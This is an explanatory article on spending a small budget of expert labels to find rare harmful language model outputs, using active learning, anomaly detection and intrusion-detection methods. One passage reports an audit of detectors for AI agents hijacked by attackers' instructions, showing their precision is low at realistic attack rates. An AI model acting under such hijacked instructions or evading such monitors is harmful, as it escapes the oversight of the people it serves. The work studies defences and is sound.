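# Finding rare dangerous model behaviors with a small budget of expert labels

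## Why rare harms use up labels

A large language model is an AI system that writes text in reply to a request. Its replies vary, so a request that gets a safe answer thousands of times may get a harmful one once. Developers can store millions of outputs, but for many harms, such as a workable poison recipe or medical advice that includes a dangerous dose, only someone with the right training can tell whether an output is harmful. Much of what people know about using experts' time well comes from other fields where it is scarce, including astronomy, network security and card fraud detection.

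The pool is the collection of unlabelled outputs. An expert label is a qualified person's judgement on whether one output is harmful, and the label budget is the number of outputs the experts can judge in the time available. The base rate, or prevalence, written p, is the share of the pool that is harmful. In the example used here, the pool has one million outputs, the base rate is 1 in 5,000, which makes 200 outputs harmful, and the budget is 1,000 labels.

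A harm that occurs at a rate of 1 in 5,000 can occur many times a day once a model is in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) calculates that a model answering a million queries a day produces about one harmful output daily if the rate is one in a million. At 1 in 5,000, the same traffic would yield 200.

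### The cost of sampling at random

If experts label outputs drawn at random, and each output has probability p of being harmful, then n labels will include np harmful outputs on average, and finding one takes an average of 1/p labels. In the example, that is 5,000 labels, five times the budget.

To be fairly sure of finding a case, a team needs more labels than the average suggests. Each draw misses with probability 1 − p, so if draws are independent, the chance that all n miss is (1 − p)^n. After 5,000 labels that chance is still 37%. Reducing it to 5% takes n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or about 15,000 labels. With the 1,000 labels available, the experts find nothing 82% of the time.

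| Base rate | Labels per find, on average | Labels for a 95% chance of any find | Chance of no find in 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 299 | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,995 | 37% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 5,000 | 14,978 | 82% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 99.9% |

*A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (Lewis and Gale, 1994) points out that if only 1 text in 1,000 belongs to a class, labeling a random sample of 500 texts will usually produce only negative examples. Those labels can't be used to train a classifier to separate the two classes, because they cover only one.

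### What an empty sample shows

A sample with no finds still puts an upper bound on the base rate. Solving the same equation, (1 − p)^n = 0.05, for p with n fixed gives the 95% bound. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is called the rule of three. For 1,000 labels with no finds, the bound is 0.3%, or about 1 in 333, which is fifteen times the true rate in the example.

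Drug safety has relied on the rule for decades. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it when a trial records no cases of a given side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing such trials, warns that recording no side effects does not show that a treatment is harmless, and that readers should ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them.

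*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) extends the rule to safety tests of language models. Zero harmful outputs on a widely used set of 520 adversarial prompts puts an upper bound of 0.57%, about 1 in 174, on the rate of harmful outputs. A model that fails once in 10,000 prompts would produce no harmful outputs on that test 95% of the time. Fewer prompts are enough for more common harms. A model that fails once in 100 prompts would have less than a 5% chance of producing no harmful outputs on 299 prompts.

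Kaur also asks how far a clean result should shift opinion between two candidate rates. In the running example, a sample of 1,000 has an 82% chance of being clean if the base rate is 1 in 5,000 and a 90% chance if it is 1 in 10,000. These chances are so close that a clean result hardly helps in choosing between the two rates. By Kaur's formula, shifting the odds tenfold toward the lower rate would take about 23,000 labels, all of them clean.

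The upper bound assumes independent draws, but test prompts often come in families of paraphrases. Kaur calculates that with families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1 within each, a set of labels carries about as much information as an independent set 29% of its size. A thousand such labels are therefore equivalent to roughly 290 independent ones, which raises the upper bound from 0.3% to about 1%. The bound also applies only to the pool that supplied the sample. If real users ask different things, finding no harm in the sample puts no limit on how often they will encounter it, unless someone can argue that the two sets of requests are alike.

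### Why a good detector still raises mostly false alarms

Software can screen outputs before experts label them, but when harms are rare, even an accurate detector can flag mostly harmless outputs. Recall is the share of harmful outputs that a detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful. Suppose a detector has 99% recall and also flags 1% of harmless outputs. In the pool of one million, it flags 198 of the 200 harmful outputs and 9,998 of the 999,800 harmless ones. Its precision is 198 out of 10,196, or about 2%.

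In general, with recall R and false alarm rate F,

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F).

When p is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless F is tiny too. Test sets hide this because they include many harmful cases. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of software that spots AI agents acting under an attacker's instructions, and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. They calculated that at a 2% attack rate, a detector that scores a random hijacked session above a random normal one 88% of the time would have a precision of 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. Changing only the share of harmless sessions that resemble attacks moved the precision between 0.039 and 0.117. At an attack rate of 1 in 5,000, the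 same recall and false alarm rate would produce about 1,200 false alerts for every true one.

A precision of 2% is far too low for blocking outputs automatically, but it is very good for choosing which outputs experts read. About one in 51 of the outputs flagged by the imagined detector is harmful, compared with one in 5,000 outputs chosen at random. Enrichment, the share of harmful items among those selected divided by the share in a random sample, is therefore nearly 100. Experts who labeled 1,000 flagged outputs would find about 19 harmful ones, compared with an average of 0.2 in a random sample of the same size. But building the detector in the first place takes harmful examples, and so does checking that its recall is 99%.

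### What an expert label costs

Figures on expert output are scarce, but *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes expert labelling at Meta. Policy makers first label a few hundred examples to set the standard. Training expert reviewers to that standard takes a couple of months, after which they produce a few hundred labels a week. Many labels then need several rounds of review and correction, and each round adds several weeks. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand good ones usually takes several months and costs at least ten times as much. At 300 labels a week, experts would need 50 weeks, before any corrections, to produce the 15,000 labels that random sampling needs for a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

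Cheaper labellers are an uncertain substitute for experts. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, compared crowd workers with Google's policy experts on two tasks that involved judging advertisements. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when two people always agree. Experts agreed with each other at about 0.8 on both tasks, while crowd workers agreed with experts at 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. Experts make mistakes too, and those mistakes matter a great deal at low base rates. Some fields have no crowd workers who can do the labelling. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, notes that marking up mentions of genes and diseases in scientific text often requires biologists with doctorates.

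### Four aims for one budget

The best way to use 1,000 labels depends on the goal. A team may want to collect as many harmful examples as it can, find at least one example of every kind of harm, train a detector, or estimate the base rate. People often confuse these goals. In *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying*, Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2012) distinguished collecting and estimating from the more usual goal of training an accurate model. They argued that the standard methods for choosing which examples to label suit neither, because a team can collect or estimate very well even if its model is wrong over large parts of the pool.

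To see the conflict, suppose a crude keyword filter is available, and the 200 harmful outputs lie as follows.

| Part of the pool | Outputs | Harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the filter | 1,000 | 150, all about chemistry |
| In a language the filter does not cover | 400 | 20, all medical |
| Everything else | 998,600 | 30, all about chemistry |

If the goal is to collect harmful outputs, the best available plan is to label everything the filter flags, which yields 150 harmful outputs but no medical cases. A team that wants every kind of harm should move some labels to the uncovered language. One output in 20 is harmful there, so labeling 60 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one medical case, but the team would find about nine fewer chemistry cases.

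*Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* (Nguyen and Garnett, 2022) shows this pull toward the easy kind in a simulation. The targets lay in the centre and four corners of a square, and a strong method for maximizing the number of finds took far too many from the centre, where they were most common and easiest to find. The paper's remedy is to give less credit for repeat finds of the same kind. If m finds of one kind are worth ln(m + 1) in total, the first adds 0.69 and the hundredth adds about 0.01. With this scoring, the team above, looking one label ahead, should turn to the uncovered language after only three chemistry finds. However, the calculation needs an estimate of how likely each output is to belong to each kind, and there is no such estimate for a kind of harm that nobody has thought of.

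Estimating the base rate requires a different way of choosing which outputs to label. Dividing 150 finds by 1,000 labels gives 15%, which is 750 times too high because of sampling bias, meaning that the way the team chose the labelled items made them differ from the pool. A sounder plan would label 300 random outputs from the flagged part, which puts its total at about 150, give or take 35, and spend the other 700 labels on the unflagged 999,000. Those 700 will almost certainly contain no harmful output, but by the rule of three there could still be about 4,300 harmful outputs among the unflagged. Nearly all the uncertainty about the total comes from these unflagged outputs, which someone collecting examples would never check. Importance sampling, which draws items with known unequal chances and then reweights them, can give a more precise estimate from the same number of labels.

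The flagged outputs are an unbalanced training set for a detector. None of them are medical, and labels on outputs that the filter already ranks correctly add little. The useful labels are on outputs near the filter's threshold, where its ranking is most often wrong.

### The active learning loop

Active learning is the standard way to look for useful labels without knowing in advance where they are. A model trained on the labels so far chooses the next items to label. The version in Lewis and Gale, which most later work follows, runs like this:

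1. Build an initial model from a few labelled examples or a list of telling words.
2. Use it to score every unlabelled item in the pool.
3. Select a small batch according to those scores.
4. Have the experts label the batch.
5. Retrain the model on all the labels so far, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The results depend on the rule in step 3 for choosing which items to label. Uncertainty sampling picks the items the model is least sure about, those whose estimated probability of being harmful is closest to one half. Highest-risk querying picks the items with the highest estimated probability. Lewis and Gale compared the two on 319,463 news headlines, using ten topics that each covered between 0.07% and 0.49% of the headlines. After 999 labels, they measured the resulting classifiers by F1, a single score that combines precision and recall. Uncertainty sampling had the higher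 average F1 on all ten topics, though no method worked on one of them. It reached 0.65 for headlines about Burma, compared with 0.20 for highest-risk querying, and 0.70 compared with 0.48 for box-office news. The test measured the quality of the classifiers, not how many relevant headlines each method found, so it gives no reason to avoid highest-risk querying when the goal is to collect examples. Lewis and Gale call highest-risk querying reasonable when the user mainly wants to see the relevant texts.

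Each run in this experiment was given three positive examples to start. At a rate of 1 in 5,000, finding three harmful examples by random sampling would take about 15,000 labels. Even so, when the three examples were not typical of their topic, the loop took a long time to start finding more. Textbook demonstrations use even easier conditions. Settles illustrates uncertainty sampling with 400 points split evenly between two classes, where 30 well-chosen labels raise accuracy from 0.7 to 0.9. Accuracy is a poor measure at a base rate of 1 in 5,000, because a detector that never flags anything is right 99.98% of the time.

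A language model can now take the place of the starting examples. Krause and Chang begin with a prompt that describes the problem and asks, for instance, whether an advertisement is clickbait, which is true of fewer than 1% of ads in live traffic. The model labels a large set of ads. Software then groups the ads labelled clickbait and those labelled benign separately, finds where the two sets of groups overlap, and sends experts pairs of similar ads with opposite labels. After five or six rounds, the larger of two models trained on 250 to 450 expert labels reached a kappa of 0.56 on the easier task and 0.38 on the harder one, compared with 0.36 and 0.23 when trained on about 100,000 crowd labels. The smaller model barely improved. The expert labels used to score the models came from the same selection of confusing cases, and about 40% were positive, so the scores don't measure what share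 of all the clickbait in live traffic either model would catch.

A prompt works only for a harm that someone can describe. *Exemplar Guided Active Learning* (Hartford, Leyton-Brown and colleagues, 2020) explains why active learning struggles to find other harms. A classifier's uncertainty scores don't account for a class it has no examples of, so under extreme imbalance, uncertainty sampling may use up the whole label budget before it finds the first example of a rare class. Some labels therefore have to go to exploration, meaning items the current model does not flag.

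Exploration can help even a team that only wants to find as many harmful items as possible. Garnett and colleagues give an example with three items and two labels. Two of the items are near-copies, so either both are harmful or neither is. The chance that they are harmful is 9%, and the chance for the third, unrelated item is 10%. Highest-risk querying labels the third item first and then one of the pair, for 0.19 expected finds. Starting with one of the pair raises this to 0.27, because if that item is harmful, the other is too, and if it is harmless, the second label can go to the third item. The gain comes from knowing which items belong together. Hartford and colleagues use the same kind of knowledge to find rare meanings of words. They take one example sentence for each meaning from a dictionary and search among the sentences most similar to it. A team looking for a harm that nobody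 has named yet can't start this way, because no dictionary has an example of it.

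## Discovering unnamed categories in sky surveys and network logs

Astronomers often search for things that nobody has described yet. A sky survey records millions of objects, each as a list of measurements such as brightness and shape. Pelleg and Moore (2004), in *Active Learning for Anomaly and Rare-Category Detection*, describe a typical case in which current theory explains 99.9% of the objects. About 99% of the rest are odd for dull reasons, such as a satellite crossing the picture or a sensor fault. Only about 1 object in 100,000 is both odd and worth studying, so an expert who checks the oddest objects first will spend nearly all their time on satellites and faults.

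But uninteresting anomalies fall into groups, and an expert who has seen one satellite trail learns little from the next. Pelleg and Moore therefore tried to show the expert at least one example of every group, however small, using as few labels as possible, a task called rare-category detection. The expert assigns each object to a class instead of only marking it interesting or dull, and can add, split or delete classes during the search. A developer using the same approach would show experts one model output of each kind and let them decide which kinds are harmful.

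### A separate list for each part of the model

Pelleg and Moore start with a mixture model, which describes the pool as several overlapping clouds of items, called components. Each component has its own centre, spread and share of the pool. Their method, Interleave, works like this:

1. Fit the mixture to the whole pool, keeping any labelled items in the class the expert gave them.
2. Assign each item to the component most likely to have produced it.
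3. Within each component, rank the items by how poorly they fit it.
4. Take the worst-fitting item from each list in turn until the batch is full.
5. Have the expert label the batch, add a component for any new class, and return to step 1.

One extra component spreads evenly over the whole space and collects items that fit no other component. Pelleg and Moore took 20 items from this component's list for each one they took from the other components' lists.

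The separate lists matter because a small group can lie where large components overlap. Each component adds some density there, so the group's overall density may not be unusually low. Pelleg and Moore illustrate this with 2,000 points in the shape of an X and 100 points in a small circle. Choosing the points with the lowest overall density picks the tips of the X, and uncertainty sampling picks points between the components, so both miss the circle. Interleave also picks mostly points along the arms, but two of its choices fall in the circle, and labels on those two are enough for the refitted model to classify every point correctly. Pelleg and Moore offer this example as intuition and have no proof that the method works in general.

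Interleave was tested on data whose classes were already known, with each label hidden until it was requested. In simulated data with ten classes, each half the size of the one before, Interleave found every class within five rounds of 50 labels. Uncertainty sampling did worse than random sampling, because the items it picks lie between known components and rarely belong to a new group. Results on real data were more mixed.

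| Data set | Records | Classes | Smallest class | Result for Interleave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy catalogue | 1,439,526 | 7 | 0.002% | Reached the smallest class after 250 labels |
| Space shuttle sensors | 43,500 | 7 | 0.01% | Found all classes in 5 rounds; the next best method took 11 |
| Network connections | 50,000 | 19 | 0.002% | Tied with a mix of low-density and uncertain items |
| Abalone (shellfish) | 4,177 | 20 | 0.34% | Random sampling did better in the long run |

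The smallest class in the galaxy catalogue had 24 members, so random sampling would have needed about 60,000 labels on average to find one of them. The model saved a huge number of labels, but the classes described the objects' shape and size, which the catalogue's measurements probably captured well. The model helped little on the abalone data, where the classes are ages that blur into each other. Network security teams use rare-category detection to look for new families of attack, but the smallest class in the network data was a single record, which can't form a group.

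### Looking for sudden changes in density

A mixture model can miss a rare group that lies inside the majority, because a large component already explains it. He and Carbonell (2007), in *Nearest-Neighbor-Based Active Learning for Rare Category Detection*, dropped the mixture and looked for places where items suddenly become more crowded. For one rare class that makes up a share p of a pool of n items, the steps are:

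1. Calculate K = np, the expected number of rare items. Find the distance from each item to its Kth nearest neighbour, and call the smallest of these distances r.
2. For each item i, count the items within distance r. Call this count nᵢ.
3. Give each item the score sᵢ = max(nᵢ − nⱼ), where j ranges over the items within distance tr of i, and t starts at 1.
4. Label the item with the highest score. If it is not from the rare class, increase t by 1 and repeat from step 3.

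An item scores high when it has many close neighbours and some other item nearby has few. Suppose 20 harmful outputs lie close together in a region that would otherwise hold four outputs. The group stands out because the region now holds 24 outputs, compared with about four just outside, and chance variation around four is only about two. If the region already held 400 harmless outputs, the same 20 would raise the count to 420, an increase no larger than chance variation.

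The method's guarantee rests on strict assumptions that the rare items fill a small ball evenly, the density of the majority changes slowly from place to place, and p is known. Under these assumptions, He and Carbonell prove that the search reaches a region around the ball where an item has at least a one-in-three chance of being rare. The rare class contributes p to that region and the majority contributes less than 2p, so the rare fraction is at least p/(p + 2p) = 1/3.

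The proof also requires the pool size n to be at least ln(3/δ)/(2p²), where δ is the allowed chance of failure. For a base rate of 1 in 5,000 and a 5% chance of failure, that is about 51 million items, far more than the million outputs in the running example. The method can still work on smaller pools. In He and Carbonell's smallest test, it found the rare class with three labels in a pool of 1,010 points, though the proof would have required at least 21,000.

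With several rare classes, the method uses the expected size of each one and skips items close to those already labelled. These are the numbers of labels it took to see every class, or the one rare class in the first row:

| Data set | Items | Density method | Interleave | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small cluster in a large cloud | 1,010 | 3 | 35 | 101 |
| Four small groups and a large X | 3,541 | 5 | 1,190 | 83 |
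| Abalone | 4,177 | 125 | 280 | 483 |
| Space shuttle sensors (sample) | 4,515 | 87 | 140 | 512 |

A mixture model can do badly when rare groups lie inside the majority. In the second row, Interleave needed 14 times as many labels as random sampling. On Abalone, it beat random sampling in this table but lost to it in the long run in Pelleg and Moore's own test. Results may depend on choices such as the number of mixture components, which He and Carbonell set equal to the number of classes.

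The method is awkward to use because it requires the size of a class before anyone has found the class. It tolerates small errors. When He and Carbonell set the proportions 10% too low, it needed only one more label on the Abalone dataset. They tested errors of up to 20%, but a team looking for an unnamed harm could be wrong by a factor of 100. *Graph-Based Rare Category Detection* (2008) introduced a later method, GRADE-LI, that needs only an upper limit on each proportion. If a random sample contains no examples of the class, the rule of three gives such a limit, although a loose one.

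Stored outputs from a language model are also likely to violate the assumption that the majority is smooth. If thousands of refusals use nearly the same words, they form the densest spot in the pool and make r tiny. The counts then pick out copies of refusals and miss a looser group of harmful outputs. Removing near-copies first would help, but any other tight group of harmless outputs would still use up at least one label.

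### Adjusting an anomaly detector after each answer

Das, Wong and colleagues (2016), in *Incorporating Expert Feedback into Active Anomaly Discovery*, had a different aim. They wanted to show the expert as many true anomalies as possible within about 100 labels, whatever their kind, and asked only whether each item was an anomaly. Their method, Active Anomaly Discovery, starts from an existing detector called Loda. Loda combines the measurements at random into many single numbers and makes a histogram of each. If f_m(x) is the height of histogram m at item x, the item's score is

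a(x) = Σ w_m · (−log f_m(x)).

An item scores highly if it falls where the histograms are low. Loda gives every histogram the same weight w_m, but some histograms pick up oddities that the expert doesn't care about. After each answer, Active Anomaly Discovery changes the weights so that labelled anomalies score in the top 3% of the pool and labelled harmless items score below that cutoff. A mistake on an anomaly counts much more than a mistake on a harmless item. The method also keeps the weights close to their equal starting values, since a few dozen answers are too few to justify a large change. The expert then labels the highest-scoring unlabelled item.

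These updates work even during the cold start, when the team has few or no labelled anomalies. Until the expert finds one, the item at the 3% cutoff stands in for it. Each "harmless" answer lowers the scores of similar items, so different ones rise to the top.

Das and colleagues tested the method on eight data sets and on smaller samples of four of them, with budgets of 60 or 100 labels from a simulated expert that never made a mistake. On every one, the method found more anomalies than Loda did without feedback. They plot the gains as curves and don't give an average. The gain mattered less on the shuttle data, where nearly all the items that Loda ranked highest were already anomalies. A rival method did better on one of the smaller samples. Anomalies made up between 0.9% and 7% of each set, so labeling 100 random items would have found about one anomaly on average in the set where they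 were rarest and about seven where they were most common.

Active Anomaly Discovery is a form of highest-risk querying. Unlike rare-category detection, it does not reward finding a new kind of anomaly, so it can use the whole label budget on one common kind.

Astronomers now use this approach on real surveys. *Enabling New Discoveries with Machine Learning* (2026) describes Astronomaly, a program that learns from an expert's scores of how interesting each object is. It led to the discovery of a new type of radio source, a ring whose physics is still unexplained. No single method works best on every data set. In *Comparing Active Anomaly Detection Frameworks* (2026), the tool Protege recovered the most anomalies on one data set, while another tool, PineForest, was faster on images from the Euclid space telescope. A search that combined the two found 799 unusual objects but required inspecting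 10,000 images, ten times the label budget in the running example.

Experts also disagree about what counts as an anomaly. *Anomaly detection in Fink. I. Discovery, follow-up, and classification of unusual sources* (2026) reports this problem in a live system that retrains Active Anomaly Discovery on experts' answers collected through a messaging app. Among the classes with enough answers, eclipsing binaries (pairs of stars that pass in front of each other) were the only one that all the experts called ordinary. One reason for such disagreements, according to *SNAD* (2026), is that a supernova specialist may miss an odd feature in a pulsating star that a specialist in those stars would recognize at once. Similarly, a chemist may miss a dangerous dose in a model's output about medicine. A search for unnamed harms therefore needs experts from several fields, which divides the labeling budget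 further.

### When rare items don't form tight groups

The review *Rare Category Analysis for Complex Data* describes the usual setting as a smooth majority and compact rare classes. If the rare items are scattered instead, finding one doesn't help locate the others. Outlier detection can still find those that lie far from everything else, but when they are scattered among ordinary items, a search based on position can do no better than random sampling. Das and colleagues point out that attackers try to create this situation by imitating normal behaviour. They say it has no statistical solution, and the designer has to choose measurements that separate the anomalies from the rest.

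For text and images, these measurements now usually come from an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes for each item so that similar items get similar numbers. *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* (Coleman, Chou and colleagues, 2020) tested whether rare classes form groups in an embedding trained without them. The researchers trained a network on 500 classes of images and searched for 450 others, each making up 0.1% to 0.2% of the pool. Each search started with five known examples and considered only the nearest neighbours of images already labelled. With 2,000 labels, or 0.3% of the pool, highest-risk querying found 74% of the images in a class on average. Searching the whole pool found almost exactly the same share, so most of these classes formed compact groups in the embedding.

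In a second collection, with classes as rare as 1 in 50,000, the examples of each class were less clustered, and the same search found 35% of them. Coleman and colleagues linked each image to its nearest neighbours and measured the share of each class that fell in its largest connected group. For "monster truck", that share was 84%, and the final classifier's average precision, which summarizes precision over all levels of recall, was 0.79. For "interaction", the share was 15% and the average precision was 0.24. Training on every label raised the latter only to 0.37, so the concept was hard to learn as well as to search for. A harm defined by its effect on the reader may be scattered and hard to learn in the same way.

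Tests on text support this concern. *SYNAPSE-G* (2025) reduced favourable film reviews to 10% of a dataset, then searched for them. Labelling the neighbours of 100 known examples gave much higher precision than random sampling, but repeated expansion soon stopped finding more favourable reviews. Reviews that share an opinion may not be close together if the embedding groups them mainly by subject.

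In *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Silcock and Löwe (2026) measured how much of a rare class a search misses when its first examples all come from one group. They looked for hateful comments about religious groups, which made up 1.3% of their pool. The 50 hateful comments they started with were all about Muslims. After 1,000 more labels, the classifier built by uncertainty sampling recognized 2% of the hateful comments about other religions, compared with 17% for random sampling. Discriminative active learning, a form of exploration, reached 55%. It trains a second classifier to tell labelled items from unlabelled ones, then picks the unlabelled items least like those already labelled. Precision stayed below 0.2 for every method. On news articles, where the missing group was sport, almost every method recognized about 90% of the sport articles.

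Exploration of this kind can also fail badly. In *Positive-First Most Ambiguous*, Zaher, Buisson and Joly (2026) started with one image from a class and five from outside it, then labelled ten images in each of 25 rounds. They divided each class into 32 clusters and measured coverage, the share of clusters in which the search found at least one image. On one set of images, discriminative active learning covered 10% of the average class, slightly less than random sampling, while uncertainty sampling covered 90%.

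The quality of the classifier probably explains much of the difference. When an embedding separates the class well, a classifier trained on a few examples can find the rest, and labelling other items turns up mostly irrelevant ones. If the separation is poor, the classifier keeps steering the search towards the kind of example it was trained on. Silcock and Löwe suggest a similar explanation. In their news task, 50% to 60% of the articles the classifier flagged belonged to the rare class, compared with about 10% of the flagged comments in the hate speech task. A team can estimate this share by labelling a few dozen flagged outputs, and should explore more if it is low.

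Positive-First Most Ambiguous, the selection rule that Zaher and colleagues propose, is for the easier situation. If f is the estimated probability that an item belongs to the class, the score is 1 − |0.5 − f| when f is at least 0.5, and f otherwise. Items with estimates of 0.55, 0.95 and 0.45 score 0.95, 0.55 and 0.45. The expert therefore sees likely members first, starting with the least certain ones, and sees likely non-members only if there is room left in the batch. This avoids the near-copies that highest-risk querying tends to return and most of the irrelevant items that uncertainty sampling returns. With the better of two embeddings for this task, average coverage after 25 rounds was:

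| Image set | Uncertainty sampling | Highest-risk querying | Positive-First Most Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, small images | 90% | 88% | 95% |
| Everyday objects, larger images | 80% | 78% | 84% |
| Plant species | 68% | 63% | 68% |

The gain almost disappeared on plants, where classes differ in small details that a general embedding may not capture. On the two sets of everyday objects, more than 80% of the images in a typical batch belonged to the class, so the method would also suit a team that wants to collect examples of it.

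Labels can improve the search space as well as the classifier. *GALAXY* (Zhang, Katz-Samuels and Nowak, 2022) retrains a network after each batch of labels and ranks the pool by the network's scores. It then finds where the ranking switches from one class to the other by repeatedly labelling the item halfway between two labelled items of different classes, and labels items on both sides of the switch. In one test, it needed 1,700 labels to reach an accuracy that took the next best method 2,500. A similar search through a fixed nearest-neighbour graph did much worse. *TripletAD* (2026) uses labelled anomalies to learn a new measure of distance between embeddings. It scored 43% higher than the next best detector on speech data with 1.65% anomalies, but only tied for the best average score on four text datasets.

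These methods need examples to learn from. Zhang and colleagues begin by labeling 100 random examples. If 1 in 5,000 outputs were harmful, a sample of that size would contain no harmful output 98% of the time. Positive-First Most Ambiguous needs only one example, but someone has to find it and recognize it as harmful. Das and colleagues suggest using Active Anomaly Discovery to collect the first examples. If the harmful outputs form a tight group but don't look like outliers, searching for changes in density is a better way to begin.

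## Intrusion detection and the attack families that labelling misses

A rare group can stay hidden even when it is compact, because the classifier used to choose which examples to label next may misclassify the group's members as harmless with high confidence. Network security researchers have studied this problem closely in their work on intrusion detection systems, which scan network traffic for attacks. Attacks in the same family exploit the same weakness or are variants of the same malicious program, and a detector trained without examples of a family may never catch it.

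*ILAB* (Beaugnon, Chifflier and Bach, 2017) illustrates the problem with five families on a line. If the items are evenly spaced from 0 to 100, the length of each family's stretch equals its percentage share of the data.

| Family | Kind | Share of items | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Benign | 45% | 0 to 45 |
| M1 | Malicious | 1% | 45 to 46 |
| B2 | Benign | 40% | 46 to 86 |
| M2 | Malicious | 4% | 86 to 90 |
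| M3 | Malicious | 10% | 90 to 100 |

A random sample of 20 items would contain nothing from M1 82% of the time. Suppose the first labelled items include nothing from M1, but do include a benign item at 80 and a malicious one at 94, with no labelled items between them. A simple detector puts its cut-off halfway, at 87, and treats everything below that as benign. Uncertainty sampling picks the item nearest the cut-off to label next, and the detector then moves the cut-off to halfway between the closest labelled benign and malicious items.

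| Round | Item labelled | Answer | New cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87, from M2 | Malicious | 83.5 |
| 2 | 83.5, from B2 | Benign | 85.3 |
| 3 | 85.3, from B2 | Benign | 86.1 |
| 4 | 86.1, from M2 | Malicious | 85.7 |

The cut-off soon settles at 86, and every further label goes to B2 or M2. M1 is 40 points from the cut-off, and the estimated chance of being malicious falls with that distance, so the detector rates M1 as less likely to be malicious than anything in B2. Uncertainty sampling would have to label all of B2, M2 and M3, which make up 54% of the pool, before it reached M1.

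The usual scores would not reveal the problem. The finished detector classifies 99% of items correctly and catches 14 of every 15 malicious ones, yet it completely misses M1, one of the three malicious families. Here the sampling bias hides a group rather than distorting an estimated rate. Labels from M1 would not be enough to fix this detector, because M1 has benign items on both sides and no single cut-off can separate it from them. But the team would learn from those labels that it needs a more flexible model or another measurement.

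Beaugnon and colleagues consider the risk especially high in intrusion detection because teams take their first labels from attacks that existing rules already catch. Attacks are too rare to find by random sampling, and the ones the rules catch probably belong to one family or a few. The keyword filter in the earlier example would leave a team with the same problem, since everything it found was about chemistry.

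### How ILAB divides the labels

ILAB, the labelling method that Beaugnon and colleagues propose, combines uncertainty sampling with a search for new families based on Pelleg and Moore's. In their tests, each round of 100 labels worked like this:

1. Train a classifier on all the labels so far to estimate p(x), the probability that item x is malicious.
2. Select the 10 unlabelled items with the smallest |p(x) − 0.5|.
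3. Split the other unlabelled items into predicted malicious and predicted benign. On each side, train a second classifier that assigns every item to one of the families the expert has already named there.
4. Fit a bell-shaped cloud to each family, and divide the other 90 labels evenly among the families. In each one, spend half on the items with the lowest density under the cloud and half on those with the highest.
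5. Have the expert mark each item as malicious or benign and name its family, adding new families where needed. Return to step 1.

The low-density, atypical items serve the same purpose as the worst-fitting items in Interleave. Including high-density, typical items keeps the training set from becoming mostly unusual items.

When the main classifier is trained, each labelled item gets the weight

w = min(total labels / labels in the item's family, 100).

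With 1,000 labels, an item in a family of 500 has a weight of 2 and an item in a family of 20 has a weight of 50, so each family has a total weight of 1,000. Each item in a family of four would have a weight of 250, but the cap reduces this to 100, which limits their effect if those items are unusual or the expert has mislabelled them.

M1 lies on the predicted benign side, so a team interested only in attacks would miss it by searching only the predicted malicious side. If the expert has separated B1 from B2, M1 is at the edge of both, and a search for atypical items should find it almost immediately. If the expert has put all benign traffic into one family, the centre of that family is at about 43, next to M1. A search for atypical items would then miss M1, and a search for typical ones would reach it only after labelling about 4% of the pool. How well the method works therefore depends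 on how finely the expert divides the harmless items, and a team looking for harm may see little reason to divide them.

### Finding a family and detecting it

Beaugnon and colleagues compared ILAB with uncertainty sampling and two earlier methods. Stokes, Platt and colleagues introduced the first, Aladin, in *ALADIN* (2008). It fills half of each batch with uncertain items and half with items that fit their predicted class poorly, spread evenly over all known classes. They tested it on 100,000 connections from KDD-Cup-99, a public set of labelled network traffic with 20 classes. After about 400 labels, Aladin had found 18 of them. Uncertainty sampling found 16 with the same type of classifier but only six with another, so the sampling bias depended heavily on the classifier.

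Aladin's classifier could miss most of an attack class even when it had labelled examples of that class. After 1,000 labels, its overall error rate was about 3%, but it missed all 1,973 unlabelled connections from an attack class called "back", although 29 of the labels were from that class. It also missed 92% of another class, "ipsweep", which had 47 labels. After another 1,000 labels, it missed less than 2% of ipsweep but still missed 99.6% of back. Stokes and colleagues suspect that normal traffic was too varied for a simple classifier to treat as one class. ILAB's weights might have helped, since each of the first 29 back labels would have counted about 16 times as much as a label on normal traffic.

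Görnitz, Kloft and colleagues (2014) present the other method in *Toward Supervised Anomaly Detection*. They fit a sphere around most of the data, adjust it to keep items labelled normal inside and labelled attacks outside, and treat anything outside as an attack. To choose the next item to label, they look for one close to the sphere's surface whose nearest neighbours include few items labelled normal. They argue that a detector for new attacks should start from a description of normal traffic. A classifier trained to separate known attacks from normal traffic may put an unknown family on either side, whereas the sphere excludes anything sufficiently unlike normal traffic, even if no one has labelled an example.

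Their test supports this argument. The training sets had 966 normal web connections and 34 attacks disguised with ordinary headers, and the attacks in the test sets came from different classes. The method separated attacks from normal traffic almost perfectly with about 30 well-chosen labels, while random labelling needed 150 to 250 labels to do the same.

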